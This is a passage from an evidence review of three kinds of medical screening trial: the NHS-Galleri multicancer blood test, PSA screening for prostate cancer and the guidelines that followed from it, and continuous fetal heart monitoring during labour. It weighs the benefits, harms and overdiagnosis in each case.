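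This can't easily explain why stage IV cancers were lower across the three rounds together. If that fall is real and about 55 people were diagnosed at stage III instead of stage IV, the benefit would depend on which cancers they had. In UKCTOCS, stage IV cancers fell by more than they did with Galleri, but there was little to gain, because ovarian cancer killed 77% of unscreened women diagnosed at stage III and 84% of those diagnosed at stage IV. Menon and colleagues note that in bowel and lung cancer, stage IV is much deadlier than the earlier stages, and that having fewer stage IV cases accounts for much of the reduction in deaths that screening achieves. Galleri detected those two cancers most often, and they made up 20% and 14% of the cancers it found. GRAIL's hope is therefore reasonable, but for many of the other cancers there is no evidence either way. Rebolj and colleagues list no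 single-cancer screening trial for seven of the 12 chosen types, including pancreatic, stomach and bladder cancer.

The extra early cancers are equally hard to interpret. The tested group had 123 more cancers of the 12 types than the untested group, and Sasieni and colleagues accept that they can't yet distinguish early diagnosis from overdiagnosis. They consider overdiagnosis unlikely because aggressive tumours release more DNA into the blood. Even if they are right, this is only partly reassuring, because a test that is better at detecting aggressive tumours may also find ones that kill people even when doctors catch them early, as seems to have happened in UKCTOCS.

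### Approval without proof

NHS England considered starting a pilot programme before the trial finished, but decided against it. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* explains that a few officials could see confidential first-year results, which did not include late-stage cancers or deaths, and that the NHS would go ahead only if those results looked extremely promising.

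American advisers were more willing to proceed. On 23 September 2026 an FDA panel voted 6 to 4 that Galleri is effective and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks. HealthDay's *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works* (2026) quotes panel member Victor van Berkel, a surgeon, who expected a benefit from finding more early cancers but did not think anyone had proved it. He called his vote "hopeful" rather than accurate. NDTV's *New Blood Test Claims To Detect Over 50 Cancers Before Symptoms* reports that panel members wanted the word "early" removed from the label's description. The FDA usually follows its advisers but does not have to.

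William Dahut of the American Cancer Society told the panel that people could die during a 20-year wait for a perfect test. That could happen if Galleri prevents cancer deaths, but the test's harms occur whether or not it does. Over the three rounds, 864 of the 1,801 positive results were false positives, and the people who received them went through urgent cancer investigations. The trial did not systematically record complications after referral, so its low rate of reported adverse events is weak evidence that follow-up tests did little harm.

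The trial may also have harmed other patients by delaying their diagnoses. Vidal describes a study by Sean Mann and colleagues at the research institute RAND, which compared waiting times in the eight trial regions with 13 others for suspected cancers that Galleri detects well, such as lung cancer. In the first six months, the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in the trial regions but fell to 26.3% elsewhere. The gap grew to 4.8 percentage points in the next six months, but after a year it was no longer statistically significant. The comparison was not randomised, but the study found no effect on waits for cancers that Galleri rarely detects, which makes a coincidence less likely.

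### Conflicting figures and missing deaths

Early reports of NHS-Galleri give several figures that seem to disagree, some of them because they describe different things. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives a 14% fall in stage IV cancers, which covers all three rounds. LBC's *Blood test to detect multiple cancers before symptoms appear ‘feasible at scale’* gives falls of "more than a fifth", which refer to the second and third rounds. Likewise, the tested group had 16% more cancers at stages I and II, but 19% more if stage III is included. Adding stage III makes the result look better, even though the trial missed its main target because stage III cancers increased.

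Other figures changed between the conference in May and the journal paper in September, though none of the differences affects the main result. The ASCO Post and LBC give 142,942 participants, but the paper reports that 142,826 people consented and 142,250 entered the randomised comparison. GRAIL reported 25% fewer diagnoses through emergency care, and The ASCO Post reported 20% fewer. The paper reports 225 such diagnoses in the tested group and 286 in the untested group, which is 21% fewer.

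Fierce Biotech's *Grail stock craters as key NHS-Galleri cancer blood test trial fails* reports that Grail will extend the follow-up by 6 to 12 months to look for a stronger effect. If the number of stage III diagnoses in the untested group catches up in that time, the main measure could move in Galleri's favour. But IARC (2024) had warned, two years before the results, that even a reduction in late-stage cancer would not guarantee that the test saves lives.

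Sasieni and colleagues plan to compare cancer deaths up to about mid-2027 and again up to about mid-2030, three and six years after the final visits in July 2024. They did not design the trial to be large enough to measure an effect on deaths, so even a worthwhile reduction might not be statistically significant.

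## PSA trials and the reversals of screening recommendations

Even the last planned comparison of cancer deaths in NHS-Galleri may come too soon to show the full effect of screening. Universimed's *Long-Term Outcomes from a Landmark Prostate Cancer Screening Trial* reports that a European screening trial had found 7 fewer prostate cancer deaths per 10,000 men after 9 years. After 23 years, the difference had grown to 22 per 10,000 (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025).

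Even the later figure is small. For each death prevented, doctors diagnosed prostate cancer in about 12 additional men, most of whom probably did not benefit from the diagnosis. Experts disagree about whether this is a good trade, and official advice has changed several times.

### What a PSA test measures

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein made by the prostate, a gland below the bladder. Some of it enters the blood, where a test can measure it. The UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026) explains that the level tends to rise with age and can also be raised by a urine infection, recent ejaculation or, most often, a harmless enlargement of the prostate. About 72% of men with a raised PSA do not have cancer, and some men with cancer have a normal PSA.

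According to *The evolving role of PSA in prostate cancer screening*, trials have used PSA cut-offs from 3 to 10 micrograms per litre to decide which men to send for further tests. A higher cut-off causes fewer false alarms but misses more cancers.

No PSA cut-off can separate dangerous cancers from harmless ones, because healthy tissue, slow tumours and aggressive tumours all produce PSA. A small aggressive tumour may raise the level less than a large benign enlargement. To judge how dangerous a cancer is, a pathologist has to grade a tissue sample (a biopsy), and even then some high-grade cancers never progress.

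Overdiagnosis is common in prostate cancer because the disease usually grows slowly and affects older men, many of whom die of something else first. In the UK, 76% of the men who die of prostate cancer are at least 75, and nearly 79% of patients live for ten years or more after diagnosis.

### Testing before the trials reported

Doctors first used PSA to monitor men who already had prostate cancer, then began testing large numbers of healthy men. Two major screening trials started in 1993, but neither published results on deaths until 2009. In the meantime, survival statistics made the test look very successful, because five-year survival had improved more for prostate cancer than for any other cancer in Welch and colleagues' comparison.

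The test's popularity then made it harder to evaluate. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* reports that more than 80% of the control group in the American trial had a PSA test outside the study.

### Three trials

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) took place in eight countries. The American trial was the prostate part of PLCO, which also tested chest X-rays and ovarian screening. The third trial, the UK's Cluster Randomised Trial of PSA Testing for Prostate Cancer (CAP), randomly assigned whole medical practices instead of individual men.

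| | ERSPC | PLCO | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 162,236, aged 55–69 | More than 76,000, aged 55–74 | 415,357, aged 50–69 |
| Screening offered | PSA every four years (two in Sweden), for two to ten rounds | PSA every year for six years | One PSA test |
| Cut-off (micrograms per litre) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Follow-up | 23 years | Up to 17 years | 15 years |
| Prostate cancer deaths, screened and control groups | 1.4% and 1.6% | 5.5 and 5.9 per 10,000 person-years | 0.09 percentage points lower with screening |
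| Ratio of death rates (95% confidence interval) | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.95) | 0.93 (0.81 to 1.08) | |

In ERSPC, screening lowered the risk of death from prostate cancer by 13%, an absolute reduction of 0.22 percentage points. Roobol and colleagues calculate that screening prevented one death for every 456 men invited (95% confidence interval 306 to 943), with 12 additional diagnoses. At the earlier 16-year follow-up, it had prevented one death for every 628 men invited, with 18 additional diagnoses.

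The absolute benefit of PSA screening grew with longer follow-up, but the relative benefit shrank. Nature (2026) reports a 20% reduction in prostate cancer deaths at 9 years and a 13% reduction at 23 years. Deaths after screening ended diluted the relative benefit, as they did in the American CT trial, although the absolute benefit in that trial stayed level.

PLCO mostly compared men who had many PSA tests with men who had somewhat fewer. Screening raised prostate cancer diagnoses by only 5%, compared with 30% in ERSPC, so doctors were also finding most of the detectable cancers in the control group. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* describes models that estimate screening would have reduced prostate cancer deaths by 27% to 32% if fewer control men had been tested. This is larger than the reduction ERSPC found, and it depends on the models' assumptions. PLCO is therefore weak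 evidence for or against screening, though it suggests that organised yearly testing adds little where most men already get tested.

The screened men in PLCO had 17% more low-grade cancers and 11% fewer high-grade ones. The mix of grades improved without a clear reduction in deaths, as the mix of stages did in the ovarian trial.

CAP had the opposite problem, because most of the men invited were never tested. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis* reports that only 33% had a valid test result, while an estimated 10% to 15% of the control group had a PSA test within ten years. Inviting about 1,100 men prevented one death. If all the benefit went to the third who took the test, their risk fell by about 0.27 percentage points, close to the figure for men invited in ERSPC. That calculation is rough, since the men who attended may have differed from those who didn't. (The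 UK National Screening Committee says that CAP had already found a small benefit at ten years, but *The evolving role of PSA in prostate cancer screening* lists no difference in deaths at that point.)

### One trial, three levels of certainty

In 2006, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found no evidence to support PSA screening, and in 2013 it found no significant reduction in prostate cancer deaths. Its 2026 update by Franco, Hwang and Jung, *Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test for prostate cancer screening*, concludes that screening probably reduces these deaths. Cochrane's *Screening modestly reduces prostate cancer deaths* explains that the trials have now followed men for long enough to detect a benefit.

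Cochrane's update covers six trials with almost 800,000 men, but Cochrane notes that its estimate of 2 fewer deaths per 1,000 men comes from just one of them. That trial is evidently ERSPC, because HealthDay's *PSA screening likely yields reduction in prostate cancer-specific mortality* (2026) gives a ratio and confidence interval for the review that are identical to ERSPC's.

Two other reviews appeared the same spring. *The benefits and harms of screening for prostate cancer in adults* (2026) combined ERSPC, PLCO and CAP and found 0.96 fewer deaths per 1,000 men invited. Its relative reduction, 12%, is almost the same as ERSPC's, but the absolute benefit is less than half as large, presumably because the review included a trial of a single test and trials with shorter follow-up. The review rates the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, while Cochrane rates it as moderate. *Effect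 of prostate cancer screening with prostate-specific antigen testing* (Nguyen, Tadayon Najafabadi and colleagues, 2026) rates it as high, but adds that a reduction in deaths does not by itself justify screening the whole population.

The reviewers mostly agree on the direction and relative size of the effect. A man deciding whether to have the test will probably care more about the absolute benefit, which is about one or two deaths prevented per 1,000 men invited to screening.

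### What treatment does for men whose cancer a test finds

A PSA test can prevent a death only if treating the cancer early works better than treating it later. The British ProtecT trial measured the difference directly. *Paradigm Shifting Research* reports that between 1999 and 2009 it enrolled 1,643 men whose localised prostate cancer had been found by PSA testing. The trial randomly assigned them to surgery to remove the prostate, radiotherapy, or active monitoring, in which doctors repeat the tests and offer treatment if the cancer progresses.

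*From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* gives the results after a median of 15 years:

| | Active monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Cancer spread to distant parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Cancer progressed | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

Chance could easily explain the differences in deaths, but with only 45 deaths in total, the trial can't rule out that surgery prevents a worthwhile share of them. Immediate treatment halved the number of men whose cancer spread. For every 21 men who had surgery instead of monitoring, one fewer had distant spread within 15 years. Preventing spread matters even for men who would not have died of the cancer, because prostate cancer in the bones can cause severe pain and fractures.

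*Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* summarises the side effects in ProtecT over the first six years. Compared with monitoring, surgery did more harm to sexual function and bladder control, and radiotherapy did more harm to sexual and bowel function. The UK National Screening Committee cites figures from national treatment guidance for the first six months:

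| Moderate or severe problems at six months | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Erections | 66% | 48% |
| Urinary incontinence | 19% | 6% |
| Bowel habits | 3% | 5% |

Many men recover, but six years after either treatment, 36% to 50% still have erectile problems, 5% to 13% have urinary incontinence and 2% to 4% have faecal incontinence.

ProtecT had no group of men whose cancers went undetected, so it could not show whether finding these cancers helped. But about 97% of the monitored men had not died of prostate cancer after 15 years, so most men whose cancer a PSA test finds have time to wait. Screening causes far more harm if doctors operate on everyone than if they monitor the men at low risk, even though the test and its accuracy are the same.

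More than half of men who start monitoring have surgery or radiotherapy within 15 years, some because they are anxious about leaving a cancer alone. On average, though, the three groups in ProtecT did not differ in anxiety or depression. ProtecT may understate how well monitoring works today. Its doctors relied mainly on PSA and had no MRI scans to help them choose suitable men, and more than a third of the participants had cancers that doctors would now class as intermediate or high risk.

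### A balance sheet for 1,000 men

ERSPC's results allow a rough estimate of what happens over 23 years if a health service invites 1,000 men aged 55 to 69 for regular PSA tests. ReachMD's *Implications of Prolonged PSA Screening on Prostate Cancer Outcomes* (2025) gives the share of men who died in each group. Roobol and colleagues' ratio of 12 additional diagnoses per death prevented gives the number of additional men diagnosed, and applying the six-year rates above to those men gives an estimate of the side effects.

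| Per 1,000 men invited | Number |
|---|---|
| Prostate cancer deaths without screening | 16 |
| Prostate cancer deaths with screening | 14 |
| Deaths prevented (95% confidence interval) | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Additional men diagnosed | 26 |
| Of these, if all have surgery or radiotherapy: | |
| – erectile problems at six years | 9 to 13 |
| – urinary incontinence at six years | 1 to 3 |
| – faecal incontinence at six years | About 1 or fewer |

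If only half of the additional men were treated, the side effects would also halve. Some older men would have had erectile problems without treatment, so the table somewhat overstates that harm. But it leaves out false alarms, biopsies, and the extra time that some men live with side effects because screening found their cancer earlier than it would otherwise have been diagnosed. It also leaves out the benefit to men who avoid an advanced cancer that would not have killed them.

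Most of the 26 additional diagnoses were probably overdiagnoses. The same calculation gives about 29 additional diagnoses at 16 years, so the unscreened men barely caught up over the next seven years. By 23 years, the survivors were roughly 78 to 92 years old, and few of those with undetected cancers were likely to live long enough to develop symptoms.

Other estimates of overdiagnosis vary widely. The UK National Screening Committee's model predicts that half of the cancers found by screening at age 60 are overdiagnosed, but the same document states that around 80% of screen-detected cancers could be left alone without affecting the man's life. *The benefits and harms of screening for prostate cancer in adults* cites one trial's estimate of 2.3% to 10.3% over 10 to 14 years. Different ages, definitions and denominators could explain much of the disagreement.

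### Would screening help men live longer?

Critics also point out that PSA screening has not reduced deaths from all causes. Prasad (2026) makes this objection in *Hiring specialists is is the problem with the USPSTF* and adds that only two of the seven European countries he counts in the trial had fewer prostate cancer deaths. CAP also found no effect on overall survival.

No existing trial could have detected the effect on total deaths that ERSPC's result implies. If half of the men die from any cause within 23 years, preventing two prostate cancer deaths per 1,000 men would lower total deaths from 500 to 498 per 1,000. With 81,000 men in each group, chance could shift the difference by about 5 per 1,000 in either direction. A trial would need roughly two million men to detect the effect reliably.

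Prasad thinks that if a benefit is too small to detect without an enormous trial, it is too small to make screening worthwhile. That view is reasonable, but it does not show that screening prevents no deaths. Without such a trial, we also cannot rule out that harms from biopsies and treatment offset part of the gain.

The comparison between countries is also weaker than it sounds. Each country had only a fraction of the deaths, so some would by chance fail to show a real benefit. The number of screening rounds also varied widely. *Overview of Performance Indicators of Prostate Cancer Screening Trials* reports that France held two rounds, Belgium, Finland and Spain held three, the Netherlands held five, and some Swedish men had as many as ten.

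### Three American recommendations in ten years

The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of volunteer experts whose grades determine which preventive services most insurers must cover free of charge. In 2008, before either major trial had reported on deaths, the panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening men under 75, and it recommended against screening men 75 or older (*Screening for prostate cancer*).

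In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommended against routine PSA testing at any age. By then, the ERSPC trial had found a small benefit and the PLCO trial had found none, while the harms of treatment were well established. CURE's *USPSTF may change viewpoint on PSA screening for prostate cancer* reports that the American Urological Association strongly protested the recommendation.

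The panel partly reversed its position in April 2017. The ASCO Post's *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Seeks Comments on Draft Recommendation Statement* reported that the new draft described the benefits and harms as closely balanced for men aged 55 to 69 and left the decision to each man. The benefit in ERSPC had grown with longer follow-up, and more doctors were monitoring low-risk cancers instead of treating them at once. The final version, *Screening for Prostate Cancer* (Grossman, 2018), gave screening at 55 to 69 a C grade, advised against screening men who express no preference for it, and still recommended against testing from age 70.

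Nobody had shown the earlier trial results to be wrong. The 2012 recommendation was a defensible reading of a small benefit at about ten years, but prostate cancer often takes longer than that to kill, so the panel was judging the trials before their full effect on deaths could be known. The slow growth of the benefit also supports the separate advice for older men, because a man of 75 would suffer the harms of treatment immediately and might not live long enough to benefit.

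The 2018 recommendation is still in place. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) describes a year and a half of cancelled meetings, dismissals and staff losses. When the panel finally met in November 2026, with eight new members, it considered three recommendations, on cervical cancer, alcohol use and depression around childbirth.

The American Cancer Society (2026) went further than the panel that month. It had previously advised most men to discuss the test with a doctor, but now recommends a PSA test every two years for men aged 50 to 69 at average risk, and every year from 45 for Black men and men with a strong family history. Wolf (2026), one of the guideline's lead authors, says in *New Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines Recommend Testing Men* that screening prevents more deaths and advanced cancers than researchers used to think, and that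 doctors have become better at limiting the harms.

### The British decision

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the governments of the four UK nations, rejected screening for all men in 2020. It then commissioned a model from researchers in Sheffield to compare dozens of possible programmes. In November 2025 it proposed screening only men with harmful variants of the *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* genes and invited public comments.

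During the consultation, geneticists presented evidence that men with *BRCA1* variants are not at high enough risk to benefit. In its final recommendation, recorded in *Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting* (2026), the UK National Screening Committee advised offering a PSA test every two years to men aged 45 to 61 who have a harmful *BRCA2* variant and a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer. It recommended against screening anyone else. Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men* (2026) reports that the government accepted the advice on 2 June and expects to start the programme in England in 2027.

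The UK National Screening Committee concluded that screening all men, or men whose only extra risk is a relative with cancer, is likely to do more harm than good, mainly because of overdiagnosis. It found too little evidence to decide about Black men, because the large trials did not show how prostate cancer progresses in them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to final recommendation from the UK National Screening Committee*, the urologist Frank Chinegwundoh says he is deeply disappointed, because Black men have double the risk and should be able to weigh the harms for themselves.

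If screening reduced deaths by the same percentage in a group with twice the death rate, it would prevent about four deaths per 1,000 men instead of two. It would probably also find more harmless cancers in that group, so higher risk does not automatically make screening worthwhile.

### Why the two countries disagree

The American Cancer Society and the British committee reached nearly opposite conclusions from the same ERSPC results. They agree that PSA screening prevents some deaths, but differ mainly on how many men with harmless cancers will be treated and how much that harm should count.

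HealthDay's *New Guidelines Recommend Regular Prostate Cancer Screening For All Middle-Aged Men* (2026) describes the American Cancer Society's plan for reducing harm. A man with a raised PSA would repeat the test within three months. If the level were still high, he would be offered an MRI before deciding on a biopsy. If the biopsy found a low-risk cancer, doctors could monitor it. Most ERSPC participants did not have these safeguards, so screening today may do less harm than it did in the trial.

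The British model already includes active surveillance and an MRI scan before biopsy, and it still predicts substantial overdiagnosis. A scan can prevent overdiagnosis only when it leads a man to skip a biopsy that would have found a harmless tumour. Surveillance starts after diagnosis, so it can spare him treatment but can't prevent overdiagnosis.

The British committee also asks whether screening is worth its cost. Its model measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), values each at £20,000, and calculates

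$$\text{net monetary benefit} = £20{,}000 \times \text{QALYs gained} - \text{extra cost}$$

A programme passes if the result is above zero. Here the QALYs depend on a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. None of its questions is about erectile dysfunction or incontinence, the two most common lasting harms of treatment. The committee says the questionnaire captures them indirectly, but it may well miss part of the harm. If it does, the true balance is less favourable to screening than the model's estimate.

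One weakness of the model is how it represents current care, which could bias its results for or against screening. British men, mainly those over 50, can already ask their doctor for a PSA test, and nobody knows how many tests are done because men ask for them. An organised programme with better rules might reduce overdiagnosis if many healthy men are already being tested haphazardly, but would increase it if few are.

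### Trials that use MRI

Newer trials are testing whether MRI can reduce the harm of screening without losing the benefit. In Göteborg-2, a Swedish trial, doctors took biopsies from some men with a raised PSA only if MRI showed a suspicious area, and sampled only that area. This approach found far fewer low-risk cancers than also sampling the rest of the prostate, but it missed or delayed the diagnosis of a few higher-risk ones. ProScreen, in Finland, adds a second blood test between PSA and MRI. Among the men invited, its first round found additional high-grade cancers and relatively few additional low-grade ones.

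These are surrogate outcomes. Finding fewer low-risk cancers is good evidence that overdiagnosis will fall, but LabMedica's *Long-Term Data Show PSA Screening Modestly Reduces Prostate Cancer Deaths* reports that it is too early to judge whether the newer combinations of tests reduce deaths or harms. *The benefits and harms of screening for prostate cancer in adults* calls for better evidence on these combinations.

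The UK's TRANSFORM trial, which began recruiting in November 2025, will compare several screening methods, including fast MRI scans and genetic tests to identify men at high risk. At least one in ten of the men invited will be Black. The researchers will measure the side effects of treatment and follow the men for at least a decade. After about a decade, ERSPC had found only a third of its eventual benefit. Meanwhile, the UK National Screening Committee's *The UK NSC’s prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (2026) says the committee will keep its model under review.

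## Fetal heart monitoring trials: more caesareans without fewer deaths or less cerebral palsy

A baby who runs short of oxygen during labour can die or suffer brain damage, so many hospitals record the baby's heartbeat continuously and deliver quickly if the recording looks alarming. Continuous recording roughly halves the number of newborns who have seizures, compared with listening to the heart at intervals. It also leads to more caesareans, and trials have not shown that it prevents deaths or cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain.

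### What the trace records

Continuous monitoring, or cardiotocography (CTG), plots the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions as two lines. Alternatively, a midwife can listen to the baby's heart with a trumpet-shaped device or a handheld ultrasound probe. According to MDedge, a news service for doctors, the midwife listens for at least a minute every 15 minutes in the first stage of labour and every 5 minutes in the second.

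Strong contractions reduce the flow of the mother's blood to the placenta and may squeeze the umbilical cord. Most babies have enough oxygen in reserve to cope. The theory behind monitoring is that a dangerous shortage of oxygen changes the baby's heart rate before it damages the brain, which leaves time for a caesarean or a delivery with forceps or suction.

*Electronic fetal monitoring, cerebral palsy, and caesarean section* (Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse, 2016) recounts that doctors once blamed most cerebral palsy on oxygen shortage at birth, and that early advocates expected monitoring to almost eliminate the condition. Studies of surrogate outcomes, such as the acidity of the newborn's blood, encouraged them. Nobody ran a trial before hospitals adopted monitoring, because doctors thought it unethical to deny the expected benefits to a control group.

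### Why a normal trace is more informative than an alarming one

A normal heart rate that varies from beat to beat and sometimes speeds up is strong evidence that the baby has enough oxygen at that moment, according to *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance*. Most abnormal patterns are poor evidence that the baby lacks oxygen, because serious oxygen shortage is rare and the heart rate also slows in many babies who are coping well with contractions.

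Karin Nelson also led a study of how poorly alarming traces predict cerebral palsy. *Uncertain value of electronic fetal monitoring in predicting cerebral palsy* (1996) drew on records of 155,636 children born in four California counties. It compared 378 randomly chosen children with 95 who had moderate or severe cerebral palsy and had been single births weighing at least 2,500 grams. Hospitals had monitored 78 of the 95 during labour.

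Two patterns were more common among the children with cerebral palsy. The odds of cerebral palsy were 3.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 9.3) when the heart rate repeatedly slowed well after a contraction began, and 2.7 times as high (1.1 to 5.8) when it varied too little from beat to beat.

But only 21 of the 78 monitored children with cerebral palsy had either pattern, a sensitivity of 27%. Those 21 were 0.19% of all the babies with these patterns, which implies a total of about 11,000. Even if performing a caesarean for every one of these babies had prevented all 21 cases, doctors would have done more than 500 operations for each case prevented.

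(The 1996 paper calls this a false positive rate of 99.8%. It means that 99.8% of the flagged babies did not have cerebral palsy, not that the test flagged 99.8% of healthy babies. The positive predictive value was 0.19%.)

### The trials

Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, last updated in 2017, covers 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Twelve compared continuous monitoring with listening at intervals, and one compared it with intermittent CTG. These are the results for continuous monitoring compared with listening:

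| Outcome | Trials | Number analysed | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean | 11 | 18,861 | 1.63 (1.29 to 2.07) | Low |
| Instrumental birth (forceps or suction) | 10 | 18,615 | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.33) | Low |
| Newborn seizures | 9 | 32,386 | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.80) | Moderate |
| Death during or soon after labour | 11 | 33,513 | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.23) | Low |
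| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 13,252 | 1.75 (0.84 to 3.63) | Low |

The review depends heavily on one large, well-conducted trial in Dublin, published in 1985. Almost 13,000 women took part, and each had one-to-one care throughout labour. Staff broke the women's waters as early as possible and gave about a quarter of them oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions. In the monitored group, staff could also check an alarming trace by testing a drop of blood from the baby's scalp.

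The Dublin trial found a much smaller increase in caesareans than the review as a whole. *Dublin randomized controlled trial of intrapartum heart rate monitoring*, a table from the Geneva medical education foundation GFMER, gives rates of 2.4% with monitoring and 2.2% without, a difference that chance could explain. Forceps deliveries rose from 6.3% to 8.2% with monitoring, and 115 of the 121 additional ones were for suspected fetal distress. GFMER also reports seizures in 12 babies in the monitored group and 27 in the other.

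The low caesarean rate may be due to Dublin's one-to-one care or its blood tests. Cochrane found no sign that access to blood tests changed the results across the trials, so they are probably not the main reason.

### Seizures prevented and caesareans added

*Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* (Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) converts the Cochrane results into absolute numbers. For every 667 women monitored continuously instead of at intervals, one fewer baby has a seizure and 15 more women have a caesarean.

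The estimated number of additional caesareans is uncertain. It corresponds to a caesarean rate below 4% in the comparison groups, but Nelson and colleagues reported that by 2016 caesareans accounted for about a third of births in the United States and a quarter in England. If monitoring still raised the rate by 63%, it would cause several times as many additional operations for each seizure prevented as in that estimate. The relative increase may well be smaller now, since doctors do many more caesareans for other reasons.

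Women attached to a monitor also cannot move around freely or use a birthing pool, which can make the pain harder to cope with.

### Why fewer seizures did not mean less cerebral palsy

Seizures in a newborn can be a sign of brain injury, so halving them should have reduced cerebral palsy if the same injuries caused both. Grant, O'Brien and colleagues (1989) checked this when the children were four, in *Cerebral palsy among children born during the Dublin randomised trial*. Nine children in the monitored group and 21 in the other group had survived seizures, and three of these children in each group had cerebral palsy. Monitoring had apparently prevented seizures in babies who would not have developed cerebral palsy anyway, though these numbers are very small.

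Most of the children with cerebral palsy had not had seizures. In total, 12 children in the monitored group and 10 in the other group had cerebral palsy, and 16 of these 22 had shown no signs of oxygen shortage during labour. Much cerebral palsy begins before labour, so monitoring during labour can't prevent it. Frasch, Evans and Steer (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of fetal heart rate monitoring*, put the share of cases with genetic origins at about 35%.

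These trials can't rule out a modest benefit. With only 22 cases, the Dublin result is compatible with a range from half as much cerebral palsy to nearly three times as much. (The higher ratio in the Cochrane table comes mostly from a second trial of fewer than 200 premature babies.) If oxygen shortage in labour caused 6 of the 22 cases, even perfect monitoring would have reduced cerebral palsy by only about a quarter. A trial would need roughly 250,000 births to reliably detect a reduction of that size. The trials are strong evidence only against the original hope that monitoring would nearly eliminate the condition.

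*Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor*, a critique of the practice, dismisses the reduction in seizures on the grounds that nobody has collected long-term data on whether it matters. Grant and colleagues did collect some, but they looked only for cerebral palsy and only up to age four. Cochrane notes that the babies from these trials are now adults and recommends studying them for other lasting effects. Until someone does, a doctor can honestly tell a pregnant woman that continuous monitoring makes seizures in her baby less likely, but not that it will protect her child from disability.

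### Could monitoring prevent some deaths?

About one baby in 300 died in the trials. At that rate, Cochrane's confidence interval for the effect of monitoring runs from about 1.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 births to 0.8 more. Preventing one death per 1,000 births would be a major benefit, and the trials were too small to rule it out. The Skeptical OB (2011), a blog that defends monitoring, quotes the review's lead author, Zarko Alfirevic, saying that a trial would need more than 50,000 women to test for an effect of that size.

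Some direct evidence also supports monitoring. In 1995 Vintzileos and colleagues combined nine of the trials and counted only deaths from oxygen shortage. MDedge's *How does electronic fetal heart rate monitoring affect labor and delivery outcomes?* reports that monitoring reduced these deaths by 59% (95% confidence interval 2% to 83%), or about one fewer death per 1,000 births. If that is correct, monitoring prevents one death for roughly every 22 additional caesareans, a trade-off many parents would accept.

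The estimate is fragile because its confidence interval almost includes no effect. Researchers also had to decide which deaths were due to oxygen shortage, and Cochrane warns that outcome assessors in many of the trials may have known which babies had been monitored. Monitoring might save some lives, but the larger Cochrane analysis, which counted all deaths, found no clear reduction.

### Adding the baby's electrocardiogram

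A better signal might help if heart-rate traces produce too many false alarms. Oxygen shortage can change the shape of the baby's electrocardiogram (ECG), a record of the heart's electrical activity, particularly in a section of each beat called the ST segment. Staff record the ECG by passing an electrode through the cervix and attaching it to the baby's head.

Cochrane's *Fetal electrocardiogram (ECG) for fetal monitoring during labour* combines six trials in which 26,446 women had either ordinary continuous monitoring or the same monitoring with ST analysis. Adding ST analysis barely changed the caesarean rate (risk ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.08), so it does not solve the problem of unnecessary caesareans. Instrumental births fell by 8%, and in the trials that reported it, staff took fewer blood samples from babies' scalps. Fewer babies had severe acidosis, a build-up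 of acid in the blood (0.72, 0.43 to 1.20), or encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function soon after birth (0.61, 0.30 to 1.22), but chance could explain both differences.

### Computer help in reading the trace

Another possibility is that the signal is adequate but people misread it, since doctors and midwives often disagree about what a trace shows. The INFANT Collaborative Group (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, tested software that analysed the trace and displayed a blue, yellow or red alert, depending on how severe the abnormality was, but gave no advice about what to do.

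The trial enrolled 47,062 women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland. All had continuous monitoring, and staff saw the software's alerts for a randomly chosen half. The main outcome combined death, encephalopathy and other serious illness that suggested the baby had been in trouble at birth. It affected 172 of 23,263 babies with the software and 171 of 23,351 without it, a risk ratio of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Caesarean rates were 24.4% with the software and 23.8% without it. Development was also similar between the groups among about 6,700 children whose parents returned a usable questionnaire two years later.

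Alarming patterns are common. About 97% of the women had at least one blue alert, 74% had a yellow one and 11% had a red one, but fewer than 1% of the babies had a poor outcome. Even if a red alert had preceded every poor outcome, more than 90% of the women with red alerts would have had babies who did well. An expert reviewed 473 of the traces and judged the last red alert to be a valid concern in only 58%. In 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's.

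The researchers had expected most poor care to come from failure to recognise an abnormal trace. A panel reviewed 71 babies who had a poor outcome and acidosis, and judged that better care might have helped 27 of them, 14 monitored with the software and 13 without it. In most of these 27 cases, staff seemed to have recognised the abnormality but then managed it badly, so software that only improves recognition could not have helped.

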